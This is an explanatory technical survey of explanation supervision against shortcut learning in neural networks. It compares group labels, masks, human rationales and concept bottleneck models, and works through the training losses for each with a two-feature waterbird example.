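# Explanation supervision against shortcut learning: marked regions, human rationales and concepts compared

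## Shortcut learning and the annotations that can counter it

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the correct label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of networks that classify cows well but fail when the cow is on a beach. Most training photographs of cows showed grass, and the networks had learned to rely largely on the grass.

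Explanation supervision is one family of remedies for shortcut learning in which people provide both labels and information about which evidence should decide the answer. For an image, they may provide a mask that marks the relevant or irrelevant pixels. For a text, they may provide a rationale, which gives their reason for the label as highlighted words or a free-form sentence. They can also label concepts, which are named intermediate properties, such as wing colour, that the model predicts before its final answer.

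### Why labels alone leave the choice open

Ordinary training adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels on a set of examples, whatever rule produces the match. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. Nothing in the images showed that shape was the intended rule. A small fully connected network learned to use position. It did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when position no longer predicted the label.

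*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts formally. A task maps input features to a target, and the people who set the task regard some of those features as relevant. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, however strong it is, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The paper's running example is sorting pictures of waterbirds from pictures of landbirds. The lake behind a bird is spurious if the task is to classify the bird, but it would be relevant, and the plumage spurious, if the task were to sort by habitat. Because the same photographs and labels could serve either task, they are not enough to determine which features are relevant.

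More data of the same kind will not solve the problem either. Waterbirds spend their time on water, so a representative sample contains the correlation between bird and background. Other correlations come from how the data were collected, for instance when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The relevant feature is usually present too, and a model could in principle use it, but Steinmann and colleagues list several reasons why it often does not. The shortcut may be easier to learn, or the relevant feature may be noisier (a bird can be small, turned away or half hidden, while a lake is usually easy to see). A large network may also memorise the few examples where the shortcut fails and learn nothing general from them.

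### How a shortcut shows up

A test set drawn at random from the same pool as the training data will not expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Exposing it requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is applied to. A shifted test is a test set in which the training data's link between shortcut and label no longer holds or is reversed.

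Waterbirds is a standard example, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, while in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often over both. Every picture also has a group label, an annotation of the example's shortcut value, which here is "water background" or "land background". Class and background together make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

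Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies worst. If $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$, then for a model $f$

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\;\frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

The minimum accuracy across groups matters because an average can hide poor accuracy on a small group. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the usual way reached 97.3% accuracy on average, with the groups weighted as in training, but 60.0% on its worst group.

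Making models larger does not reliably close such gaps. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 publicly available models that match pictures to text, each with at most 3.6 billion parameters. Model size correlated well with accuracy on ImageNet, a general object-recognition benchmark (Spearman's ρ of 0.68), but hardly at all with worst-group accuracy on a benchmark that contains two shortcuts at once (0.05). Training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did. The amount of data had a correlation of 0.41, and models trained on curated datasets did much better than those trained on unfiltered datasets of similar size.

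Accuracy under shift is evidence about a model's behaviour. Researchers also try to see what a single prediction is based on, usually with an attribution map, which scores how much each input feature contributed. On a photograph it looks like a heat map, and the highest scores might be on the ripples beside the bird. The simplest kind is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. If $p$ is the probability the model assigns to "waterbird" and $x_d$ is the brightness of pixel $d$, the score at $d$ is $\partial p/\partial x_d$, and a large value at a ripple means that a slight change to that ripple would change the probability. The input gradient is a local measure, and *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) points out that it can be too small to be informative when the model is far from changing its prediction.

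An attribution map can be judged on its plausibility or its faithfulness, and much of the later dispute depends on distinguishing the two. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In practice, researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with what a human marked as relevant. For example, a map that highlights the bird's head is plausible, but it is unfaithful if blanking out the head leaves the prediction unchanged while blanking out the lake reverses it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model reasons would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation method is perfectly faithful,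 and propose assessing how faithful a method is and on which inputs.

### One photograph, five annotations

Many experiments in this field use the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB, which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. If a photograph of a western grebe, a black-and-white diving bird, swimming on a lake has only a species label, the neck, the eye, the beak and the ripples could each be what makes it a grebe. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, describe this as the credit-assignment problem: many features of an example could be responsible for its label, and the learner needs a lot of data to work out which ones are. A person could help in at least five ways.

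The annotation that takes the least effort is a **group label**, here "water background". A training procedure can use group labels to require good performance on grebes without water too, provided the data includes some, but the label alone does not mark the water as irrelevant. Someone must also have identified the shortcut already. *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a method for finding unanticipated associations in vision-language models, because nobody has a full list of them in advance. The number of groups also doubles with each binary shortcut, so two classes and two such shortcuts make eight groups.

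A **mask** over the lake shows where the irrelevant evidence is in this particular picture. The annotator does not need to guess which background feature the model might exploit, because everything outside the bird is masked. However, the mask does not show which of the bird's own features matter. It is also of little use when the shortcut overlaps the evidence, as when all the grebe pictures come from one camera with a bluish cast. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Going Beyond XAI*, warn that coarsely drawn boundaries can cut off parts of the object, so that naive supervision teaches the model to ignore features it needs.

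A **list of attributes** gives the properties that matter but not their locations. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* how the CUB annotators labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, including 15 choices for belly colour. A model can still get an attribute right for a bad reason, such as predicting "red eye" from the lake in the background if the red-eyed birds in the training set are mostly on water. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that a model relying on spurious correlations can score well on concepts when the validation data are skewed in the same way. Because the individual CUB answers are noisy, they also take a majority vote within each species, so every training photograph of a given grebe species gets the same list whether or not the bird's eye is visible.

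If the photograph has a caption, an annotator might **highlight words** in it. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a western grebe as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water". The annotator might mark "white neck" and "black back" but not "in the water". For a model that reads the caption, this works as a mask over text. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they need not mark everything, so an unmarked word may be irrelevant, or the annotator may simply have marked enough already. The marked phrases may also be insufficient for the label, since the same description would fit a Laysan albatross. Nor do they show where the features are in the image. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (2017) adds that link by matching phrases such as "white eye" to boxes in the image.

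Finally, the annotator could write a **sentence of reasons**, such as "this is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye." The red eye distinguishes the grebe from the albatross, and neither the caption nor the mask singled it out. A sentence can also explicitly rule out a shortcut ("the lake is irrelevant"). But sentences are the hardest annotations to turn into a training signal, because their words have to be connected to pixels or to the model's internal quantities. Training a model to write such sentences does not make that connection. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator that learns from human explanations as their example of a model whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

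### From annotation to training signal

Most methods that use masks or highlighted words fit one template. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\min_f\;\; L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}\big(\xi(f,x,y),\,e\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its label and $e$ the human annotation, while $\xi$ is a procedure that computes an explanation of the model's prediction, typically an attribution map. The task loss is large when the model gives the grebe photograph a low probability of being a grebe. The explanation loss is large when the map disagrees with the annotation, for instance by putting high scores on the lake. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the explanation loss counts relative to the task loss. At zero the annotation has no effect, and as $\lambda$ grows, training increasingly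 favors a map close to the annotation over a good fit to the labels. Gao and colleagues include a third term for general properties of a good explanation, such as sparsity, which needs no annotation.

The template rests on a premise stated by Ross and colleagues, that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them should change that behaviour. If the explanations are not faithful, training can lower the explanation loss by producing a better-looking map while the model still relies on the lake for its answer. Masked-input training does not depend on maps. It uses the same mask to remove or scramble the lake in the picture and trains the model on the altered copy.

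Concept supervision constrains the model's concept predictions rather than an attribution map. The model first computes concept predictions $\hat c=g(x)$ and then its answer $\hat y=f(\hat c)$. A joint training objective can still be a task loss plus $\lambda$ times a second loss, but the second loss now compares $\hat c$ with the concept labels. In a concept bottleneck model, the architecture adds a constraint of its own, because the final answer depends on the image only through the concept predictions. Koh and colleagues build one from an ordinary network by resizing a single layer so that it has one unit per concept.

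Group labels can be used to counter a shortcut without adding an explanation term to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues use them to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, so their method is a natural alternative to explanation supervision when the shortcut is known.

These lines of work started separately. Zaidan and colleagues introduced annotator rationales in 2007 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They deleted the highlighted passages from copies of each review and required a linear classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. In 2017, Ross and colleagues introduced the input-gradient penalty, which applies to any differentiable model. Koh and colleagues revived concept bottlenecks in 2020. Versions from about 2009 had also predicted attributes first, but end-to-end networks overtook them in accuracy.

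Whether explanation supervision is worth doing depends on which kinds change a model's behaviour when the data shift, rather than just its explanations, and on how much annotation time they take. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that agreement with human masks cannot show whether behaviour has changed, so behaviour needs its own tests. Zaidan and colleagues recognised from the start that annotators could label more examples in the time they spend marking reasons, and conjectured only that marking reasons is the better use of that time in some situations. A fair comparison therefore sets explanation supervision against ordinary training on the larger set of labelled examples that the same annotation time would have produced.

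## How masks and concepts enter the training objective

A mask can define a penalty on the model's attribution map, leaving the training image unchanged, or it can specify how to alter the image. Concept labels are targets for an intermediate layer of the network.

A model with two input features can show what each objective does. Suppose it sorts waterbirds from landbirds. The feature $x_1$ measures how much the bird itself looks like a waterbird, and $x_2$ is 1 if the background contains water and 0 otherwise. The model computes a score, or logit, $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with weights $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$, and converts it to the probability of "waterbird", $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A waterbird in an awkward pose might have $x_1=0.2$. With water behind it, $p$ is 0.90. Without the water, $p$ is 0.55. The model classifies both pictures correctly, but most of the first picture's score comes from the water.

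The mask entry $m_d$ is 1 if the annotator has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the mask here is $m=(0,1)$. The symbol $\odot$ stands for feature-by-feature multiplication.

### Penalties on attribution

Ross and colleagues add one term to the usual loss. With predicted probabilities $\hat y_{nk}$ for example $n$ and class $k$, and labels $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, they minimise

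$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the label loss, and the last is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term, the attribution penalty, takes the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities and squares its entries for the masked features. It is zero for any example without a mask, so annotators can mark only part of a dataset. If the mask covers every feature, the penalty becomes a general smoothness penalty of the kind Drucker and Le Cun used in 1992.

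In the two-class example the sum is $\log p+\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to the water feature is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=(1-p)\,w_2-p\,w_2=(1-2p)\,w_2 .$$

At $p=0.9$ this is $-1.6$, so the squared penalty is 2.56. At $p=0.55$ it is $-0.2$, and the penalty is 0.04. The picture with water therefore adds 64 times as much to the penalty as the picture without, although the weight on the water is 2 in both cases. At $p=0.5$ the penalty is zero for any weight, because a change in $x_2$ raises one log-probability by as much as it lowers the other. With more classes, the changes cancel in the same way when all classes are equally probable. Training can therefore lower this penalty by reducing the weight on the water or by making the model less confident, although lower confidence on correct answers raises the label loss.

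The penalty could use the gradient of some other quantity. Ross and colleagues report that log-probabilities worked better in practice than probabilities, and that summing over classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone. In the small model the choice makes a large difference to which pictures count:

| Quantity to differentiate | Gradient on the water feature | Size at $p=0.9$ | Size at $p=0.55$ |
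|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | $p(1-p)\,w_2$ | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Log-probability of the predicted class | $(1-p)\,w_2$ | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Summed log-probabilities | $(1-2p)\,w_2$ | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Difference between the two logits | $w_2$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A penalty on the input gradient of the probability acts mostly on undecided predictions and hardly at all on confident ones. With summed log-probabilities, the penalty acts mostly on confident predictions instead. The gradient of the logit difference is 2 everywhere, equal to the weight.

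Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, chose the logit difference for medical scans, where the mask covers everything outside a lesion. Their concern was equipment and scanner settings that differ between hospitals and that no doctor would use for a diagnosis. With $z_1$ and $z_0$ as the logits for "unhealthy" and "healthy", the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\Big\|\,m\odot\frac{\partial\,|z_1-z_0|}{\partial x}\Big\|_2 .$$

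A simpler version penalises the gradient of $z_1$ alone. The difference was proposed as an alternative because a pixel that moves both logits equally does not affect the decision. If the small model added $3x_2$ to both of its logits, the gradient of $z_1$ on the water would rise from 2 to 5, while the difference and every prediction would stay the same. But the loss based on the difference applies only to tasks with two classes.

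All of these penalties shrink gradients on irrelevant features, where the right value is always zero. Ross and colleagues decided against enlarging the gradients on the bird, because nobody knows in advance how large gradients on relevant features ought to be. They should often be small when the model is far from changing its answer. In the small model, the gradient of $p$ on the relevant feature is $p(1-p)w_1$, which is 0.25 at the decision boundary but only 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Penalising small gradients there would penalise confident predictions made for the right reason.

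Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that steering a model away from wrong reasons does not necessarily lead it to the right ones. They are right, because the penalty on $x_2$ does not constrain $w_1$. The model must still learn the relevant evidence from the label loss, and if the mask misses a second shortcut, the model may learn that shortcut.

#### Setting the weight of the penalty

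The usual way to choose $\lambda_1$, by accuracy on held-out data, fails when those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the label loss and the weighted penalty are roughly equal, and found that being wrong by a factor of ten did little harm. In most of their experiments, the unweighted penalty was about a thousandth of the label loss, so they used $\lambda_1=1000$. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the label loss becomes negligible and the model guesses at random. For the waterbird over water, the label loss is $-\ln 0.9\approx0.105$ and the squared gradient is 2.56, so the two terms are equal at $\lambda_1\approx0.04$.

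The two terms also push $w_2$ in opposite directions. For the same picture, a small increase in $w_2$ lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.10 and raises the squared gradient at 3.71. At $\lambda_1\approx0.027$ the effects cancel and the picture leaves $w_2$ at 2, while at 0.04 the penalty is stronger. Tao and Shokri argue that in deep networks this opposition can slow training or trap it in a poor solution, so they minimise the two losses in alternation instead. Some opposition is unavoidable, though, because the penalty is needed only when the label loss favours the shortcut.

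#### Losses that pull attribution towards a mask

Alignment losses set a target for the relevant region. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) gives the general form as $d\big(\Phi_y(x),M(x)\big)$, where $\Phi_y(x)$ is the attribution map for class $y$, $M(x)$ is the mask of relevant features, and $d$ measures the mismatch between them, for example by absolute difference or binary cross-entropy.

Attributions and masks are on different scales, so Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, a method for models that answer questions about images, compare only their directions. In the form that Dembinsky and colleagues use, with $\xi$ a map of non-negative scores that sum to one,

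$$L_{\text{align}}=1-\frac{\xi\cdot M}{\|\xi\|\,\|M\|} .$$

Their related "invariance" loss, $\|\xi\odot m\|_1$, is the share of total attribution that falls on irrelevant features.

Normalising the map removes the dependence on confidence. In the small model, any of the gradients in the table above puts a third of the attribution on the bird and two thirds on the water, whatever $p$ is. But normalising also makes it possible to lower the loss by raising $w_1$ without reducing $w_2$. If $w_1$ rises from 1 to 8 and $w_2$ stays at 2, the water's share falls from 0.67 to 0.20, and the alignment loss falls from 0.55 to 0.03. The model then depends less on water relative to plumage, but its response to water is unchanged. A landbird with $x_1=-0.2$ over water gets $z=-1.6+2=0.4$, so the model still classifies it as a waterbird. Raising $w_1$ does not lower Ross and colleagues' unnormalised penalty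 in this way.

Alignment also depends more on the quality of the mask. A segmentation mask has the same value on every pixel of the grebe, so an exact match would spread attribution evenly over the plumage, although the red eye may be what identifies the species. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) compares losses for bounding boxes and finds that the Energy loss is more robust to annotation errors because it does not require uniform attribution inside the box. Automatic segmentation tools also introduce errors, and *From Attribution to Action* reports that imprecise masks from these tools can lower a model's performance.

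Any differentiable attribution method can supply the map. Ying and colleagues tried several, including some that hide one feature at a time and measure the effect, and the plain input gradient worked best.

#### Gradients beyond a single point

An input gradient describes the model only at the training example. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, replace the gradient at the example with the largest gradient within reach of it:

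$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\Big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f\big(x+m\odot\xi\big)\Big\|_2 .$$

The search changes only the masked features. For the waterbird without water, with $\epsilon=1$, it can vary $x_2$ from $-1$ to 1. The gradient of the small model's summed log-probabilities is 0.2 at the example itself, and its largest value in this range is 1.6, at $x_2=1$. The search therefore detects the model's dependence on water even though the picture contains none.

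The exact maximum is intractable for a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations: the largest gradient among random perturbations, a gradient-based search, and a provable upper bound. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, had already suggested penalising second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes around a point.

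#### Contextual decomposition

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replace the gradient with a method called contextual decomposition. For a chosen group of features $S$, it passes two quantities through the network layer by layer and splits the logits into

$$g(x)=\beta(x_S)+\gamma(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the contribution of the group and $\gamma$ is everything else. In the small model, the contribution of the water is $w_2x_2$, which is 2 for the picture with water and 0 for the picture without, while the gradient of the logit is 2 for both. A penalty on contributions therefore acts only on examples where the shortcut is present.

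Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds to the label loss

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\|\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\big\|_1 ,$$

after converting the contributions to the scale of probabilities. The target $t_{i,S}$ is the importance that the group ought to have, usually zero. It can also be positive. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the researchers raised the importance of race so that the network would learn how race interacts with the other attributes, with the aim of making its error rates more equal.

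Because $S$ can be any group, CDEP can penalise some shortcuts that occupy the same pixels as the evidence. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit class its own colour in training, so a mask could not remove the colour without removing the digit. Since a single pixel carries colour but no shape, they penalised the contributions of randomly sampled single pixels but not those of larger groups. This worked only partly, and it requires that the shortcut, but not the evidence, be visible in a single pixel.

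CDEP also uses fewer computing resources in some settings. Minimising a penalty on an input gradient requires the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles memory use even for the simplest methods. CDEP avoids this because it computes contributions in the ordinary forward pass. If only the last layers of a network are being retrained, CDEP can also skip the frozen layers.

### Training on altered copies

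Ross and colleagues considered altering the input but decided against it, because deleting the marked features treats an imprecise mask as exact, and perturbing them requires someone to decide what a sensible perturbation is for each kind of data. Altered copies are attractive because they change the evidence available to the model, so training needs only the ordinary label loss.

#### Foreground-only copies

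The simplest method keeps the relevant features and fills in the others:

$$\tilde x=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot b,\qquad L_{\text{suff}}=L_{\text{task}}\big(f(\tilde x),y\big).$$

Ying and colleagues call this the sufficiency objective, because the relevant features alone should be enough to give the right answer. They add it to the loss on the original picture. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) includes a control trained only on masked copies and tested on unaltered pictures.

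The effect of this depends on the fill value $b$. If the small model's copy sets $x_2=0$, the waterbird's probability drops to 0.55 and its loss rises from 0.10 to 0.60. Training on the copy raises $w_1$ but doesn't change $w_2$, because a weight multiplied by zero has no effect on the loss. The copy therefore strengthens the right evidence without directly weakening the shortcut. Training on the original picture still increases $w_2$, though less and less as $w_1$ grows. If training uses only the copies, the label loss never updates the weight on the water, which stays at its initial value apart from weight decay.

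If the copies instead take their backgrounds from other pictures at random, the background varies independently of the label. Training then penalises the shortcut itself, whereas a constant background only hides it. For example, when a landbird with $x_1=-0.2$ appears over water, the model gives it a 0.86 probability of being a waterbird, and correcting that error pushes $w_2$ down at a rate of 0.86. A waterbird over water pushes $w_2$ up at a rate of only 0.10.

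Researchers have chosen different fills. Dembinsky and colleagues use the average background colour of their dataset. Ying and colleagues, whose inputs are lists of numbers describing regions of an image, compared several values and chose a vector of −1s. Viviano and colleagues shuffle the background pixels, in a new order each time the network receives the picture. Shuffling destroys shapes and positions without changing the distribution of brightness, so it removes a ripple or a hospital tag but would preserve a background that is bluer on average for one class.

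#### Low confidence without the foreground

A copy can also remove the bird and keep the lake. The right answer is then "unknown", and Ying and colleagues train the model to spread its probability evenly over the classes:

$$L_{\text{unc}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,f(x_u)\big),$$

where $x_u$ is the picture with its relevant features replaced and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is a relative of the contrast that Zaidan and colleagues used for film reviews.

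In the small model, removing the bird means setting $x_1=0$. With a water background, $p$ is then 0.88 instead of 0.5, the loss is 0.43, and only shrinking $w_2$ reduces it. This objective therefore changes the shortcut weight and leaves the relevant weight unchanged, while training on a foreground-only copy with a zero fill does the reverse.

Training a model to be uncertain when the evidence is missing requires a mask that removes all of it, including traces of the object's outline. A bird cut out along its edge leaves a bird-shaped hole, so Dembinsky and colleagues cover the object with a circle large enough to enclose its bounding box. An incomplete mask does more harm with this objective than with others, because it trains the model to be uncertain when real evidence is present.

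Ying and colleagues also tried to make predictions agree between copies with the same foreground and different amounts of background:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_e)\,\|\,f(x_{e\cup u})\big),$$

where $x_e$ keeps only the relevant features and $x_{e\cup u}$ keeps a random selection of the irrelevant ones as well. In their tuning experiments, a penalty on attribution outside the mask did better, so their final method combines that penalty with the task loss and the sufficiency, uncertainty and alignment terms. This gives five weights to set. Dembinsky and colleagues, who tested the four added terms separately as well, found that the combination did not reliably keep the benefit of the best single term.

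#### Matching activations

Instead of comparing predictions, Viviano and colleagues compare what happens inside the network. Their ActDiff loss is

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda_{\text{act}}\,\big\|o_l(\tilde x)-o_l(x)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $o_l$ is the output of layer $l$ before its nonlinearity and $\tilde x$ is the copy with a shuffled background. If the lake affects the layer, the two outputs differ and the loss rises. The network still receives the whole picture during training, unlike one trained only on masked copies, so it has to learn to ignore the background when the background is there. In the small model, with $z$ as the layer's output and a fill of zero, the difference for the picture with water is exactly $w_2=2$, however confident the prediction is.

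A variant replaces the distance with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to predict from the activations whether the input was masked. The main network learns to classify the pictures while making the discriminator fail. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the activations carry no usable information about the background. Viviano and colleagues found it much harder to get this version to converge.

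Tao and Shokri also match activations, but they insert an extra linear layer between the network's feature extractor and its classifier. One step trains the whole network on the labels. The next passes the masked picture through the feature extractor and adjusts only the extra layer to make the features of the full picture resemble those of the masked one. Their masks are much smaller than an object outline. They mark a small square around the beak to separate indigo buntings from blue grosbeaks, which they treat as identical except for beak size. The annotator must know which part of the bird is sufficient for the label, but the mask can exclude irrelevant features on the bird itself.

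#### Random, adversarial and certified perturbation

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, treat the mask as a list of features that may change freely. A model that ignores them should give the right answer whatever values they take, which leads to the objective

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big\{\ell\big(f(x^{(n)}),y^{(n)}\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\varepsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x^{(n)}+\varepsilon\odot m^{(n)}),y^{(n)}\big)\Big\}.$$

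Here $\ell$ is the label loss, $\kappa$ limits how far each masked feature can move, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the perturbed copy. For the waterbird over water and $\kappa=1$, the worst perturbation lowers $x_2$ from 1 to 0, and the loss becomes 0.60. With $\kappa=2$, it lowers $x_2$ to $-1$, the probability falls to 0.14 and the loss rises to 1.95. If $\kappa$ is smaller than the shortcut's effect on the input, the model can rely on the shortcut without a large loss on the perturbed copy.

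The maximum is again hard to compute for a deep network, and Heo and colleagues study three substitutes. **Avg-Ex** averages the loss over $K$ random perturbations:

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(x+\varepsilon_j\odot m),y\big),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

For small noise in the two-feature model, this adds approximately $\tfrac12\sigma^2p(1-p)w_2^2$ to the average loss, which is $0.18\sigma^2$ at $p=0.9$ and $0.50\sigma^2$ at $p=0.55$. Random noise therefore acts most strongly where Ross and colleagues' penalty is weakest.

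**PGD-Ex** uses projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation of the masked features that raises the loss most. It repeatedly moves these features in the direction that raises the loss and returns them to the allowed range whenever they leave it. The search may miss the true maximum, so a low loss doesn't prove that the model is insensitive to the masked features.

**IBP-Ex** provides such a proof. Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each input, $[x-\kappa m,\;x+\kappa m]$, and computes a range for every unit in each successive layer. The logits end up with lower bounds $l$ and upper bounds $u$. The loss then uses the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for every other class:

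$$\alpha\,\ell\big(l\odot\bar y+u\odot(1-\bar y),\,y\big),$$

where $\bar y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For the small model with $\kappa=1$ the logit lies between 0.2 and 4.2, and since the model is linear, those bounds are exact. In a deep network they become looser with size, and Heo and colleagues advise using IBP-Ex only for networks of fewer than four layers.

They also add the gradient penalty to either PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex. Perturbation covers a neighbourhood of the input, which a gradient at one point cannot do. The gradient penalty helps when there are too many masked features to search reliably for a bad perturbation.

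### Concepts as targets

Masks refer to positions in the input, however they enter the objective. Koh and colleagues instead train a concept bottleneck model to predict named properties, or concepts. A function $g$ predicts the concepts from the image, and a function $f$ predicts the answer from the concepts. They train the two functions in three ways, using a loss $L_Y$ on the answer and a loss $L_{C_j}$ on each concept $j$.

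The *independent* bottleneck fits each function to the human annotations:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_{i,j}L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),c_j^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_iL_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),y^{(i)}\big).$$

In training, $f$ receives only the true concepts, so a lake can affect the final answer only if it leads $g$ to a wrong concept. The drawback is that at test time $f$ has to work from $g$'s imperfect predictions, which differ from the inputs it was trained on.

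The *sequential* bottleneck fits $g$ in the same way, then trains $f$ on its predictions:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_iL_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),y^{(i)}\big).$$

Now $f$ can adapt to errors in the concepts, but it can also exploit them. Koh and colleagues pass $f$ the concept logits, which are real numbers, instead of yes-or-no answers. If the logit for "red eye" tends to be slightly higher over water, $f$ can use that difference even when the yes-or-no prediction is the same.

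The *joint* bottleneck trains both functions at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_jL_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

The loss on the answer now changes $g$ as well, and can adjust the concept predictions to carry any information that improves the answer. Information about the label that passes through the concept predictions but isn't part of the concepts' meaning is called leakage, and the joint bottleneck's loss directly rewards it. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with one layer sized to the number of concepts. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, it becomes the sequential bottleneck. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda=0.01$ for birds, where the sum runs over 112 attributes, so the concept losses together have a weight of 1.12.

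None of the three losses directly penalizes $g$ for using the lake, so $g$ can still learn to predict a concept from it. It helps that several species share each concept. Suppose half of the white-necked species live on water and half on land. Water then predicts "waterbird" well but "white neck" poorly, so $g$ has to use other features. If nearly all the white-necked birds in the training set are on water, the bottleneck learns the shortcut too. This matters particularly for the bird data, where the concept labels are assigned per species. In Koh and colleagues' other dataset, of knee X-rays, radiologists assessed ten properties separately for each image.

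The multitask variant uses the same labels without the bottleneck. A shared network $h$ feeds two separate outputs, and training minimises

$$L_Y\big(f(h(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_jL_{C_j}\big(g_j(h(x)),c_j\big).$$

In the multitask model, the concept loss encourages $h$ to compute useful features, but the answer need not depend on them, and a feature for "lake" can go straight from $h$ to $f$. A person therefore cannot correct the answer by correcting a concept. Changing "red eye" from no to yes changes only the list of concepts, whereas in a bottleneck model it changes the input to $f$. If a model computes its answer from the concepts and the image together, information from the image can also bypass the concepts.

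### Penalties on concepts

A bottleneck model can predict every concept correctly and still give weight to the wrong one. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a dataset of images of geometric objects in which this happens. One class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training set, but its colour is random in the test set. Its colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so an attribution map that highlights the cube doesn't show which of the two the model uses, and no mask can separate them.

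Their model has a concept module, which turns the picture into a table with one row per object and columns for shape, size, colour, material and position, and a reasoning module, which predicts the class from the table. Each module has its own explanation and can receive its own correction:

$$L_{\text{expl}}=\lambda\sum_i r\big(A_i^v,\hat e_i^h\big)+(1-\lambda)\sum_i r\big(A_i^s,\hat e_i^g\big).$$

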